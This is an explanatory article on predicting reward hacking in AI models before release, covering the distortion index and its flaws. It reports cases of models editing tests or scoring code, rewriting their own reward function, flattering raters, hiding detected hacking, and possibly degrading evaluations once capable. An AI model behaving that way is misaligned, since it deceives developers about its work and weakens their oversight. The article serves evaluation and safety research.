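# Assessing an AI System's Vulnerability to Reward Hacking Before Deployment

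## What reward hacking is and what the assessment must predict

In reward hacking, an AI model scores well on the measure its developers use to train or judge it, without doing what they meant the measure to capture. Mild cases include a chatbot that flatters users because human raters liked flattery, while a more blatant case is a coding agent that edits the tests it was supposed to pass. Developers or outside evaluators carry out a vulnerability assessment before release to predict on which aspects of quality a particular model will behave this way, in which direction and, if the evidence allows, how often.

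### Training against a score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The robot learns a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which maps a prompt to a probability for each possible answer.

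Large language models learn first from internet text and then, in many cases, by reinforcement learning, and the number has to come from somewhere. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, describe three sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices. It gives every answer a score r, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely it should be that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Training then adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

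average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and the KL term measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of the model it started as. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Another method is the same but replaces the human raters with an AI judge. The remaining method doesn't use preferences. Instead, a program checks the answer, for instance by running a test suite on code. A grader is a program, rubric or model that decides whether an output passes.

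Each of these scores is a proxy, the researchers' term for a stand-in for what the developers want. Wang and colleagues compare each score to lossy compression, because one number has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so very different answers end up with the same number. For example, a checker that tests only the last line can give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reaches the same result. Early in training, the proxy and the quality of the answers usually rise together. Further optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare when the developers built the evaluator, and for those answers the score can keep rising while quality falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a principle familiar from economic policy that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

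The same thing can happen without any training, when a developer picks the best of several candidate models by their benchmark scores. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, treat benchmark scores and reward signals as related cases of one problem, in which a proxy stops being a reliable measure of its target when it is used for selection or optimisation. They do not claim that every such failure has the same cause.

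### Neglect, exploitation and interference

The term covers three kinds of behaviour, and an assessor has to look for each in a different place.

In neglect, the least noticeable form of reward hacking, the model puts little effort into whatever the score leaves out. *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark of code maintainability, includes a task in which an agent extends a small addition function over three steps to handle more types of number. An agent can pass every unit test by writing a separate version of the function for each type. The tests check the sums but not the code's structure, so the score doesn't penalize this clumsy design, and later steps tend to build on it.

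A test suite can leave a large part of code quality unmeasured. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the automated tests of a standard benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes. The estimate adjusts for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. Their objections ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not fix the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they can do. The result also does not prove that training against tests caused the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements, since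 a model may write untidy code because it lacks skill.

Exploitation means gaming a flaw in what the score does measure. If raters mistake length for thoroughness, the reward model learns the same mistake and the policy learns to pad. If they cannot tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the policy learns to flatter. If the grader is a test suite, the policy can learn to write code that returns the right results for the tests' own inputs and fails on others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case, involving a reward signal for a "Nerdy" chatbot personality. OpenAI's audit, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, found that in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the signal tended to score an answer mentioning goblins or gremlins above an answer to the same problem without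 them. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Anyone who had compared scores for answers with and without goblins could have seen this unintended preference in advance.

Some models go further and interfere with the measurement itself. In a November 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations, the US standards agency NIST cites METR's observation of models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an earlier, controlled demonstration. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. The rate was below one per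 cent in environments outside the training set, and neither retraining on honest behaviour nor harmlessness training eliminated the tampering. The training series was artificial, though, and may have no counterpart in ordinary practice.

The boundaries between the three are not sharp. An agent that produces work so long and tangled that the grader misses its errors has made the measurement worse without tampering with the grader. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes this kind of degradation from the ordinary shifting of effort towards whatever the evaluation covers. The distinction matters because widening an evaluation helps when a model neglects what the evaluation leaves out, but a model that can degrade the evaluation may undo the improvement. The paper conjectures, with only a partial argument, that sufficiently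 capable models will move from shifting effort to degrading the evaluation.

Evaluators also disagree about whether individual cases count as reward hacking, mostly when the instructions were loose. NIST holds that a measurement's validity depends only on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it was breaking an unwritten rule.

### When a score can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

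J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy J₁ is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises J₁ but lowers the true objective J₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on it while being worth less to the owner. The second proxy still gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen, so an assessor who relied on the formal definition alone would overlook that an unhackable proxy can permit neglect.

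Their central theorem is that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true objective can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or the two rank all policies in the same order. Considering only near-optimal policies does not remove this limit. Nontrivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, but learning is not normally restricted to such a set. Although the proof concerns finite environments with simple reward functions, Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from data are "almost certainly hackable".

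Almost any score can be hacked, so an assessment that asked only whether hacking is possible would be useless. Hackability is also, in the paper's words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, including pairs that training would never come across. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, but training a robot to wash dishes won't produce that policy. In 2022, Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings, and optimisation led to hacking in five. An assessor has to find out which of the many possible hacks this model will come to use under this training.

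### What goes in and what comes out

How much an assessor can say depends on what they can examine. The reward signal is the most useful. With full access to a reward model, an assessor can calculate how its score responds to a small change in each aspect of an answer. An assessor who can only submit answers and see their scores can still change one attribute at a time and compare the results. For graders and training environments, the assessor can read the tests, try to pass them dishonestly, and check which files and tools the model could alter. The assessor can also collect sample answers from the model, trained or untrained. Past user traffic shows what people actually ask for, which no invented test set reproduces exactly.

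Not all assessors have access to these materials. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment research blog that outside evaluators generally cannot see real user conversations, because these are private. They also generally cannot see a model's unedited written reasoning, which can reveal whether a wrong answer was an honest mistake. An outside assessor may have only the finished model, and must then infer from its behaviour what the training rewarded.

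The assessment's basic output is a ranked list of quality dimensions (separately describable aspects of good output, such as accuracy, brevity or honest reporting) that marks those most at risk. Each entry should show whether the risk is too much effort or too little. A covered dimension, one that the evaluation rewards, may get too much effort, as length does when raters favour long answers, or too little if the evaluation rewards it less than it should. An uncovered dimension is at risk of neglect. Wang and Huang produce such a list with a distortion index, the ratio of the weight a model in effect gives a dimension to the weight it should give it. High values indicate a risk of excess effort, and low values a risk of neglect.

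The assessment needs to predict a rate, not just a ranking, so that a developer knows whether to expect a problem once in ten conversations or once in a hundred thousand. One such rate is the hack rate, the share of attempts in which the model uses an exploit. A model's hack rate can change with the conditions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants a known vulnerability in command-line tasks, found that an instruction not to hack lowered the hack rate but did not bring it to zero. For most models, the rate fell further as the instructions disclosed more about the vulnerability. A forecast therefore has to specify the conditions its rate applies to.

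### Before training, during it and after

A prediction is most useful before training, when the developer can still easily change the reward, tasks or settings, but it also rests on the least evidence then. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts the onset of hacking in small coding models, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. Its forecasts use records from a few earlier runs and sample answers from the starting model, but nothing from the run being predicted. The starting model's hack rate was a poor guide, since some models that hacked more at the outset took longer to reach onset. Other early predictions concern the form of hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) predicted that certain faulty graders would teach a model to pad its answers with citations. Citation counts rose above their starting range in a few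 of its training runs and stayed level or fell in all the others.

The assessor can watch hacking develop during training. In the same experiments, the researchers plotted an exact measure of the true objective against the proxy at every step. With one faulty grader, the two began to diverge almost immediately. Real tasks rarely have an exact measure of the true objective, so developers review samples of the model's attempts, fix the loopholes they find and continue training. Deng and colleagues warn that loopholes can multiply faster than developers fix them, and that penalizing detected hacking can teach the model to hide it.

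After training and before release, the assessor can measure the finished model's behaviour directly. The behaviour being assessed also changes slightly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes the exploitation of rewards in training from "deployment-time specification gaming", in which a finished model exploits a flaw in the task that a user has given it. This behaviour may well come from training, but it can occur when no reward is present. Assessors can test the model on tasks with deliberately planted flaws, or have it respond to real past conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did with OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. This stage provides the strongest evidence, but problems are also most expensive to fix because the developer has already paid for the training.

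### Scoring a prediction

A ranked list calls for a rank correlation, which compares the predicted order with the observed one. The usual version, Spearman's, runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for a complete reversal. For n items without ties it equals

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's predicted and observed rank. If an assessor ranks four dimensions and gets only the top two the wrong way round, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. With so few items a high value can easily be luck. Deng and colleagues obtained 0.85 across eight training set-ups. A rank correlation is also blind to size, so a forecast can put every item in the right place and be wildly wrong about how often each problem occurs.

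Some predictions are yes-or-no, such as whether the model will game a dimension or whether a given output is a hack. The common measure for these is AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked true case ranks above a randomly picked false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. Suppose an assessor ranks ten dimensions by risk and the model goes on to game three of them. There are 21 ways to pair a gamed dimension with an ungamed one. If the gamed dimension ranks higher in 18 of those pairs, the AUC is 18/21, or about 0.86.

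Forecasts of misbehaviour rates need an error measure that works across very different magnitudes, because some misbehaviour occurs in a large share of attempts and some in a few conversations per hundred thousand. Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of half or double the true rate scores 2. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 against an actual 35.2, which scores about 21. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so they add half a case to every count and one to the number of trials before calculating each rate. The measure gives the same score to a forecast of one in a million against an actual twenty in a million as to a forecast of 1 per cent against an actual 20 per cent, so a developer deciding whether to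 release a model will also want to see the raw rates.

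## A formula that ranks quality dimensions by risk

Wang and Huang's distortion index applies an idea from the economics of pay to AI training. Workers who are rewarded only for the easily measured part of a job are likely to neglect the rest. An assessor can calculate the index for each quality dimension from how much the dimension matters, how much the evaluation rewards it and how strongly the reward influences the model. The resulting ranking is more reliable than the paper's rule for interpreting individual index values, which fails even in an example with two dimensions.

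### Workers with several tasks

Economists describe incentive problems in terms of a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. In early formal theories, the agent had a single task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent with several tasks, or one task with several aspects, and a principal who can measure only some of them. Its leading example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills tested. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

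Holmström and Milgrom treated attention as a single resource that a worker can divide freely among tasks. A bonus for one task then draws attention away from the others, and the best bonus can be zero even when the employer can measure that task perfectly. For example, a homeowner can easily prove that a builder finished late, but not that the builder was discourteous or careless about details. If careless work is worth nothing, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to stop taking care, the homeowner does better to pay a flat fee. The argument assumes that people do some work without extra pay and, up to that point, divide their time as the employer asks. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), on the economics prize Holmström shared that year, draws the same lesson for teachers, who would balance their effort better on a fixed salary.

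In Wang and Huang's version, the developer is the principal and the AI system is the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom asked which pay scheme the principal should choose, whereas Wang and Huang take the reward as given and work out how the agent will divide its effort. They expect numerical results because developers can examine a reward model's structure directly.

### Deriving the index

The agent has a fixed budget of effort, B, to divide among N quality dimensions. For a language model, one can think of effort as anything limited that it could spend on one aspect of an answer or another, such as reasoning steps or space in the reply. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality g(eᵢ), and each extra unit of effort adds less quality than the one before. The developer gives each dimension a true weight wᵢ, so the true value of the work is

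W = Σ wᵢ g(eᵢ), summed over all N dimensions

The evaluation covers only K of these dimensions and gives each of them a reward weight rᵢ. The reward is

R = Σ rᵢ g(eᵢ), summed over the K covered dimensions

Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the two:

λR + (1 − λ)W

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward drives the agent's behaviour. When λ is 1, only the score affects how the agent spends its effort. When λ is 0, the agent serves the developer's true aims on every dimension, measured or not. Wang and Huang describe lowering λ as improving "preference internalization".

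One more unit of quality on a covered dimension adds λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ to the agent's objective. On an uncovered dimension it adds only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Dividing these amounts by the true weight gives the distortion index:

Dᵢ = λ · rᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a covered dimension

Dᵢ = 1 − λ for an uncovered dimension

The next step is to find out how the agent divides its effort. At its best division, it cannot gain by shifting a little effort from one dimension to another, so the last unit of effort must bring the same return everywhere:

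Dᵢ wᵢ g′(eᵢ) = μ

Here g′ is the extra quality from a little more effort, and μ is the budget multiplier, the amount by which the agent's objective would rise if its budget grew by one unit. The division that would serve the developer best, eᵢ°, meets the same condition with the true weights alone:

wᵢ g′(eᵢ°) = μ°

Dividing the first condition by the second leaves

g′(eᵢ) / g′(eᵢ°) = (μ/μ°) / Dᵢ

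Because returns diminish, g′ falls as effort rises. A dimension therefore gets more than its ideal effort exactly when its D exceeds μ/μ°, the ratio of the two budget multipliers.

Wang and Huang's main result, proved by contradiction, is that uncovered dimensions always get too little effort. Suppose an uncovered dimension got at least its ideal effort. Then its index, 1 − λ, would have to be at least μ/μ°. All uncovered dimensions have the same index, so all of them would get at least their ideal effort. Every covered dimension with a positive reward weight has a higher index, so it would get more than its ideal. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible. The proof requires only that the reward has some influence (λ above 0), that at least one dimension is rewarded and that at least one is left out. It holds whether the score comes from human raters, an AI judge or a program.

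This proof also assumes that reward weights are never negative, which may not hold for real rewards. If raters prefer padded answers, brevity has a negative reward weight although users value it. Suppose brevity and honest sourcing each have a true weight of 0.5, but their reward weights are −0.4 and 0. With λ at 0.5 and quality equal to twice the square root of effort, sourcing gets 96 per cent of the effort instead of 50. An assessor should therefore look for dimensions with negative reward weights as well as those the reward leaves out.

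*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) had earlier reached a harsher result. It modelled a robot that has limited resources and optimises a proxy covering only some of the attributes its owner values. It proved that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. For example, a recommendation system might optimise advertising revenue and engagement quality when its designers also value diverse content and community well-being. True value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system diverts more resources to the two attributes in the proxy. The result corresponds to a λ of 1, where an uncovered dimension has an index of zero and gets no effort. Wang and Huang's milder conclusion, that uncovered dimensions get some effort but too little, depends on λ being below 1.

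Wang and Huang turn the formula into a procedure with seven steps:

1. List the quality dimensions of the task, drawing on experts, published research and users.
2. Estimate the true weights, by eliciting people's preferences or asking experts to score the dimensions.
3. Work out the reward weights, by calculation with full access to the reward model and by experiment without it.
4. Calculate D for each dimension, using 1 − λ for those that the evaluation does not cover.
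5. Rank the dimensions by D.
6. Add monitoring for the dimensions most at risk, or adjust the reward model.
7. Check whether the agent is close to the level of capability at which it would start to degrade the evaluation. If it is, put the evaluation's robustness ahead of its breadth.

The procedure has steps for estimating w and r, but none for estimating λ.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer cares about three qualities in an assistant's answers: accuracy, with a true weight of 0.5, agreeableness, with 0.2, and honest sourcing, with 0.3. Raters can judge a pleasant tone more easily than a factual claim, so the reward model gives accuracy 0.4 and agreeableness 0.6. Nobody checks the sources. Let λ be 0.5, and let quality again be 2√e. The indices are then

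- accuracy: 0.5 × 0.4/0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9
- agreeableness: 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 + 0.5 = 2.0
- honest sourcing: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

With this production function, each dimension's share of effort is proportional to the square of Dᵢwᵢ. That product is 0.45 for accuracy, 0.40 for agreeableness and 0.15 for sourcing, so they get about 53, 42 and 6 per cent of the effort, respectively. The ideal division, which uses the squares of the true weights, is about 66, 11 and 24 per cent.

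An assessor sees quality, which changes less than effort when returns diminish. The quality of sourcing only halves when its effort falls to a quarter of the ideal, and agreeableness doubles in quality with about four times its ideal effort. The overall loss is smaller still, since the assistant delivers 92 per cent of the value possible with the same budget when the three qualities are added up with their true weights. A developer who tracked only an overall rating might not notice that the sourcing had become half as good.

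The result depends heavily on λ:

| λ | D: accuracy, agreeableness, sourcing | Effort shares (%) | Share of attainable value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 66, 11, 24 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.96, 1.40, 0.80 | 63, 21, 16 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.90, 2.00, 0.50 | 53, 42, 6 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 0.84, 2.60, 0.20 | 39, 60, 1 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.80, 3.00, 0.00 | 31, 69, 0 | 72 |

For every λ above zero, the order is agreeableness, accuracy, sourcing. The order stays the same because D rises with r/w, the ratio of a dimension's reward weight to its true weight, and λ affects only how far apart the values are. An assessor can therefore rank the dimensions without knowing λ, as long as the same λ applies to all of them.

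### Where too much effort begins

Wang and Huang say that the index predicts both the direction and the severity of hacking on each dimension. According to the paper's corollary on direction, a dimension gets too much effort if D is above 1 and too little if D is below 1. But the first-order conditions imply that the dividing line is μ/μ°, not 1. In the worked example that ratio is 1.007, which is close enough to 1 that the corollary still classifies all three dimensions correctly.

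The corollary fails in a simpler case. Suppose two dimensions have true weights of 1 each, and the evaluation rewards only the first, with a weight of 0.9. With λ at 0.5, D is 0.95 for the first dimension and 0.5 for the second. By the corollary, both should get too little effort, which is impossible when the agent spends its whole budget. With the same production function as before, the first dimension gets 78 per cent of the effort instead of 50. Its D of 0.95 is well above the ratio of the multipliers, which is 0.76.

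The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the true weights stay at 1 and λ at 0.5, but the reward is 1.2 for the first dimension and 3 for the second, the indices are 1.1 and 2.0. Both are above 1, yet the first dimension gets only 23 per cent of the effort.

A higher D also doesn't necessarily mean more effort, so the ranking doesn't reliably predict where most of the effort will go. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 4, the evaluation gives the first dimension a reward weight of 2 and ignores the second, and λ is 0.2. The first dimension has a D of 1.2 and the second 0.8. The second still gets 88 per cent of the effort, compared with an ideal share of 94 per cent, because it matters four times as much and the reward has only a modest influence. The first has the higher D because the index measures departure from the ideal, and the first gets 12 per cent of the effort, about twice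 its ideal share of 6 per cent.

### What the ranking still tells

The ranking is more reliable than the cut-off. The same ratio μ/μ° applies to every dimension, so a single point divides the list, with dimensions above it getting too much effort and those below it too little. Unless every dimension has the same D, the one with the highest D must get too much effort and the one with the lowest too little, because the budget has to balance. Only dimensions in the middle of the list could fall on either side. These conclusions hold for any production function with diminishing returns, even if effort improves some dimensions faster than others.

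Part of that doubt comes from units. The agent's behaviour depends on the proportions among the weights in its objective, so doubling them all changes nothing. But the index compares those weights with true weights on whatever scale the assessor chose. If the assessor rescales the true weights in the first counterexample to sum to 1, and does the same with the reward weights, λ has to be 0.31 instead of 0.5 to describe the same agent. The indices become 1.31 and 0.69, on the correct sides of 1, even though the agent still spends 78 per cent of its effort on the first dimension. Dividing each D by the average of all the Ds, weighted by w, gives the same values more quickly.

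A similar ambiguity arises when researchers infer a person's preferences from pairwise choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to personalise models. Its estimates use a weight for each quality and a "temperature" that controls how strongly differences in quality affect the choice. Doubling the temperature and every weight leaves all predicted choices unchanged, so the researchers fix the scale by requiring the weights to sum to one.

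Normalisation makes the weighted average of D equal to 1, so the dividing point usually falls near 1. It is exactly 1 if quality grows with the logarithm of effort, but it can differ for other production functions. Suppose the true weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the reward gives the first two dimensions weights of 0.42 and 0.58 and doesn't cover the third, and λ is 0.5. The first dimension then has a D of 1.025. If quality equals 2√e, the dividing point is 1.06, so the first dimension gets 44 per cent of the effort instead of 47, even though its D is above 1. Any normalised value close to 1 is therefore best treated as undecided.

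The index also doesn't rank the uncovered dimensions against each other, since they all have the same value, 1 − λ. If the evaluation ignores honest sourcing, privacy and maintainable code, those three tie. The true weights can break the tie, because the same proportional loss of quality hurts the developer more on a dimension with a higher weight. The uncovered dimension with the highest weight therefore deserves attention first.

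Economists have a summary measure that avoids the problem of units. In Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, two numbers describe a performance measure, its distortion and its risk. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, builds on Baker's work with an index of agreement between what the principal values and what the measure rewards:

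(Σ wᵢrᵢ)² / (Σ wᵢ² · Σ rᵢ²)

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. It is 1 when the reward weights are proportional to the true ones, and multiplying every reward weight by ten does not change it. The weights in the worked example score 0.52. A developer could use it to choose between two candidate reward models, but it doesn't identify the dimension at fault; the distortion index is meant for that.

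The name "distortion index" has a second meaning. The *reward-lens* software library (Nadaf, 2026) includes a function of that name, which Nadaf presents as an implementation of Wang and Huang's framework. The function estimates how well a set of probes covers each dimension and returns the shortfall. A high value marks a dimension that the evaluation barely measures, whereas in Wang and Huang's formula such a dimension has a low value. The library's formula does not compare reward weights with true weights, so it would miss the excess effort on agreeableness. Nadaf proposes validating the function but does not report having done so.

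### Limits of the formula

Wang and Huang acknowledge that quality dimensions can be correlated. Effort spent on reasoning, for example, can improve both accuracy and coherence, so effort on a covered dimension may also improve an uncovered one. They argue that this reduces the neglect of uncovered dimensions but doesn't eliminate it, as long as some of them are imperfectly correlated with all the covered ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom had found that the same consideration affects how much to reward. The case for rewarding test scores is stronger if teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, and weaker if the two compete for the teacher's time.

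For a single dimension, correlation can reverse the formula's result. Suppose an evaluation doesn't measure emotional warmth, but the effort that makes answers agreeable also makes them warm. A reward that produces too much agreeableness will then produce too much warmth, even though the formula gives warmth the index of a neglected dimension. Budde gives an example of how far interaction between tasks can shift an assessment. The principal values only the first of two tasks, but the performance measure rewards both equally, which gives an agreement index of one half. If work on each task makes the other easier, the ideal plan includes some of both, and the corrected index is three quarters. Budde concludes that what matters is how well the resulting effort matches the ideal effort, which the weights alone do not determine.

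The choice of dimensions also adds uncertainty. Wang and Huang accept that the list depends on the analyst, and say that their results hold for any list that the evaluation doesn't fully cover. That is true of the general result, but an individual index can change a great deal. If an assessor in the worked example had merged accuracy and honest sourcing into one dimension called "reliability", that dimension would have had a true weight of 0.8, a reward weight of 0.4 and a D of 0.75. This moderate figure would not have shown that sourcing received no reward at all.

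It also isn't always clear when an evaluation covers a dimension. A single reward model might judge an entire answer, including qualities that nobody has listed, but Wang and Huang argue that its single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the model is. This conflicts with their own index. If a single score rose with every quality in proportion to its true weight, every dimension would have the same D and the agent would divide its effort ideally. An assessor should therefore check which qualities affect the score, and by how much, rather than count the scores. In practice a learned score is unlikely to have the right weights, and Wang and Huang also argue that as agents get more tools, the list of qualities outgrows what any practical evaluation can cover.

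The simple formula also applies only when each extra unit of quality is worth the same. When it isn't, Wang and Huang replace the fixed weights with the local rates at which true value and reward change with quality. They evaluate these rates at the agent's final behaviour, which an assessor does not know before training. Agreeableness, for example, may be valuable in small amounts but a nuisance in large ones, so an index calculated from the starting model's answers could understate the distortion that training later produces. Recalculating the weights on answers from partly trained versions would help, but it would give assessors less early warning.

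λ is the hardest quantity to determine. It describes a model's choices as if they came from maximising a weighted mixture of the score and the developer's wishes. It does not correspond to any known component of an AI system, and the model need not contain a separate goal for each. Economists can test the weaker claim that some stable objective could explain a finite set of choices made under different budgets. The claim holds if the choices are free of certain inconsistencies, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that language models can look rational under such tests in some narrow domains and fragile in others. It also finds that no study has yet run the standard diagnostics directly on the policies that newer, relaxed alignment objectives produce. A model whose choices change with the wording of a prompt may not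 have a single λ to estimate.

Wang and Huang allow for differences between dimensions. They describe developers who record an agent's failures in instruction files and later train on those corrections, which they interpret as lowering λ for those behaviours. The ranking then depends on λ. An uncovered dimension on which the model has had a lot of such training could have an index of 0.9, while one without it could have an index of 0.3. This breaks the tie between uncovered dimensions, but the assessor needs a separate estimate of λ for each.

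λ also affects what a developer should do about a bad ranking. A second corollary holds that wider coverage and better internalisation are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, and Wang and Huang conclude that developers should improve them together. The sign of their own formula points the other way. It implies that the loss from a high λ is greatest when coverage is poor, so widening the coverage makes a reduction in λ less valuable. At the extreme, an agent with a λ of zero already divides its effort ideally, and extra coverage adds nothing. Within the theory, the two remedies are closer to substitutes. A developer may still have good reason to pursue both, because neither λ nor the coverage is known with much confidence.

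### The capability threshold

The theory so far treats the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang then consider an agent whose work becomes harder to evaluate as its capability grows. They represent greater capability as a larger effort budget B. Longer chains of tool use and more intricate reasoning give a grader more to check, so a grader whose output stays the same size captures a smaller share of the work. They therefore assume that the number of dimensions the evaluation effectively covers never rises with capability. This limit on coverage could arise even if the agent isn't acting strategically.

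They next suppose that the agent can also use part of its budget to degrade the evaluation on purpose. They conjecture that there is a capability threshold, B*, above which the agent stops putting its whole budget into the work and uses some of it to make the work harder to assess. Their argument compares marginal returns. An agent with a small budget puts little effort into any dimension, so a little more effort improves quality by more than any finite gain from degrading the evaluation. As the budget grows, the return to honest work falls and the return to degradation, by assumption, rises until it is the larger of the two.

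Wang and Huang present this as a conjecture because they have not proved that the net benefit of degradation rises steadily with capability. If it doesn't, the two returns might cross more than once, and there would be no single threshold. The agent's objective, as they first define it, also doesn't explain why degradation would benefit the agent. When an evaluation stops covering a dimension, the agent stops receiving reward for it, which is a loss if no reward weight is negative. For the agent to gain, they have to assume in addition that gaming brings a reward that grows with capability. This is plausible, since a grader that can't follow an argument may give it full marks, but the original theory doesn't imply it.

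They use the threshold to derive a second conjecture, the "capability trap": just above B*, a more capable agent may leave the developer worse off, because the losses from a degraded evaluation outweigh the gains from better work. They present this as an economic version of Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their version, the agent's objective stays the same while the relative returns to working and to degrading the evaluation change. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a separate formal model, where a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy does worse than one with limited capability. This makes the pattern more credible but does not confirm that degraded evaluation causes it.

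In the seventh step of the procedure, the assessor compares the agent's capability with an estimate of B*, but the paper gives no method for making that estimate. The threshold B* depends on how much coverage an agent can remove with a given amount of effort, which nobody has measured, and B is an abstract budget that does not translate into a benchmark score. An assessor can more easily examine the assumption behind the step by planting known errors in outputs of increasing length and complexity and recording the share the grader misses. If that share rises steeply, the evaluation needs strengthening whether or not the model has reached any threshold.

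## Listing the quality dimensions and weighing them

To calculate the distortion index, an assessor needs a list of quality dimensions and a true weight for each. Both depend on human judgement. The ranking will misplace a dimension if its weight is wrong and omit it if it isn't on the list.

### Asking experts, users and models

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using language models as judges, advises evaluators to start from the goal of the evaluation rather than from what the judge can check. This matters especially in a vulnerability assessment, because a model is most likely to neglect what the judge can't check.

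*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared lists of criteria from experts, lay users and language models. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users of such services wrote criteria for answers to three prompts in their field, and five language models did the same. The experts drew on professional standards. One dietitian, for example, wanted any recommended cereal to contain less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared more about layout and plain language, and the models mostly restated the prompt.

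The experts, lay users and models then read three AI answers to each prompt and revised their lists. The experts and lay users added criteria for errors and omissions they had noticed. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. The models' new criteria mostly described things the answers already contained, so they could easily have missed a flaw common to all the answers. The models dated from 2024 and had only a minimal prompt, and current ones may do better.

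Reading outputs can also distort a list. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed nine developers as they graded a model's outputs. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, but some also relaxed the criteria they had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun but later wanted to accept outputs in which most were. An assessor can guard against this by writing a first list before reading any outputs and recording a reason for each criterion they relax.

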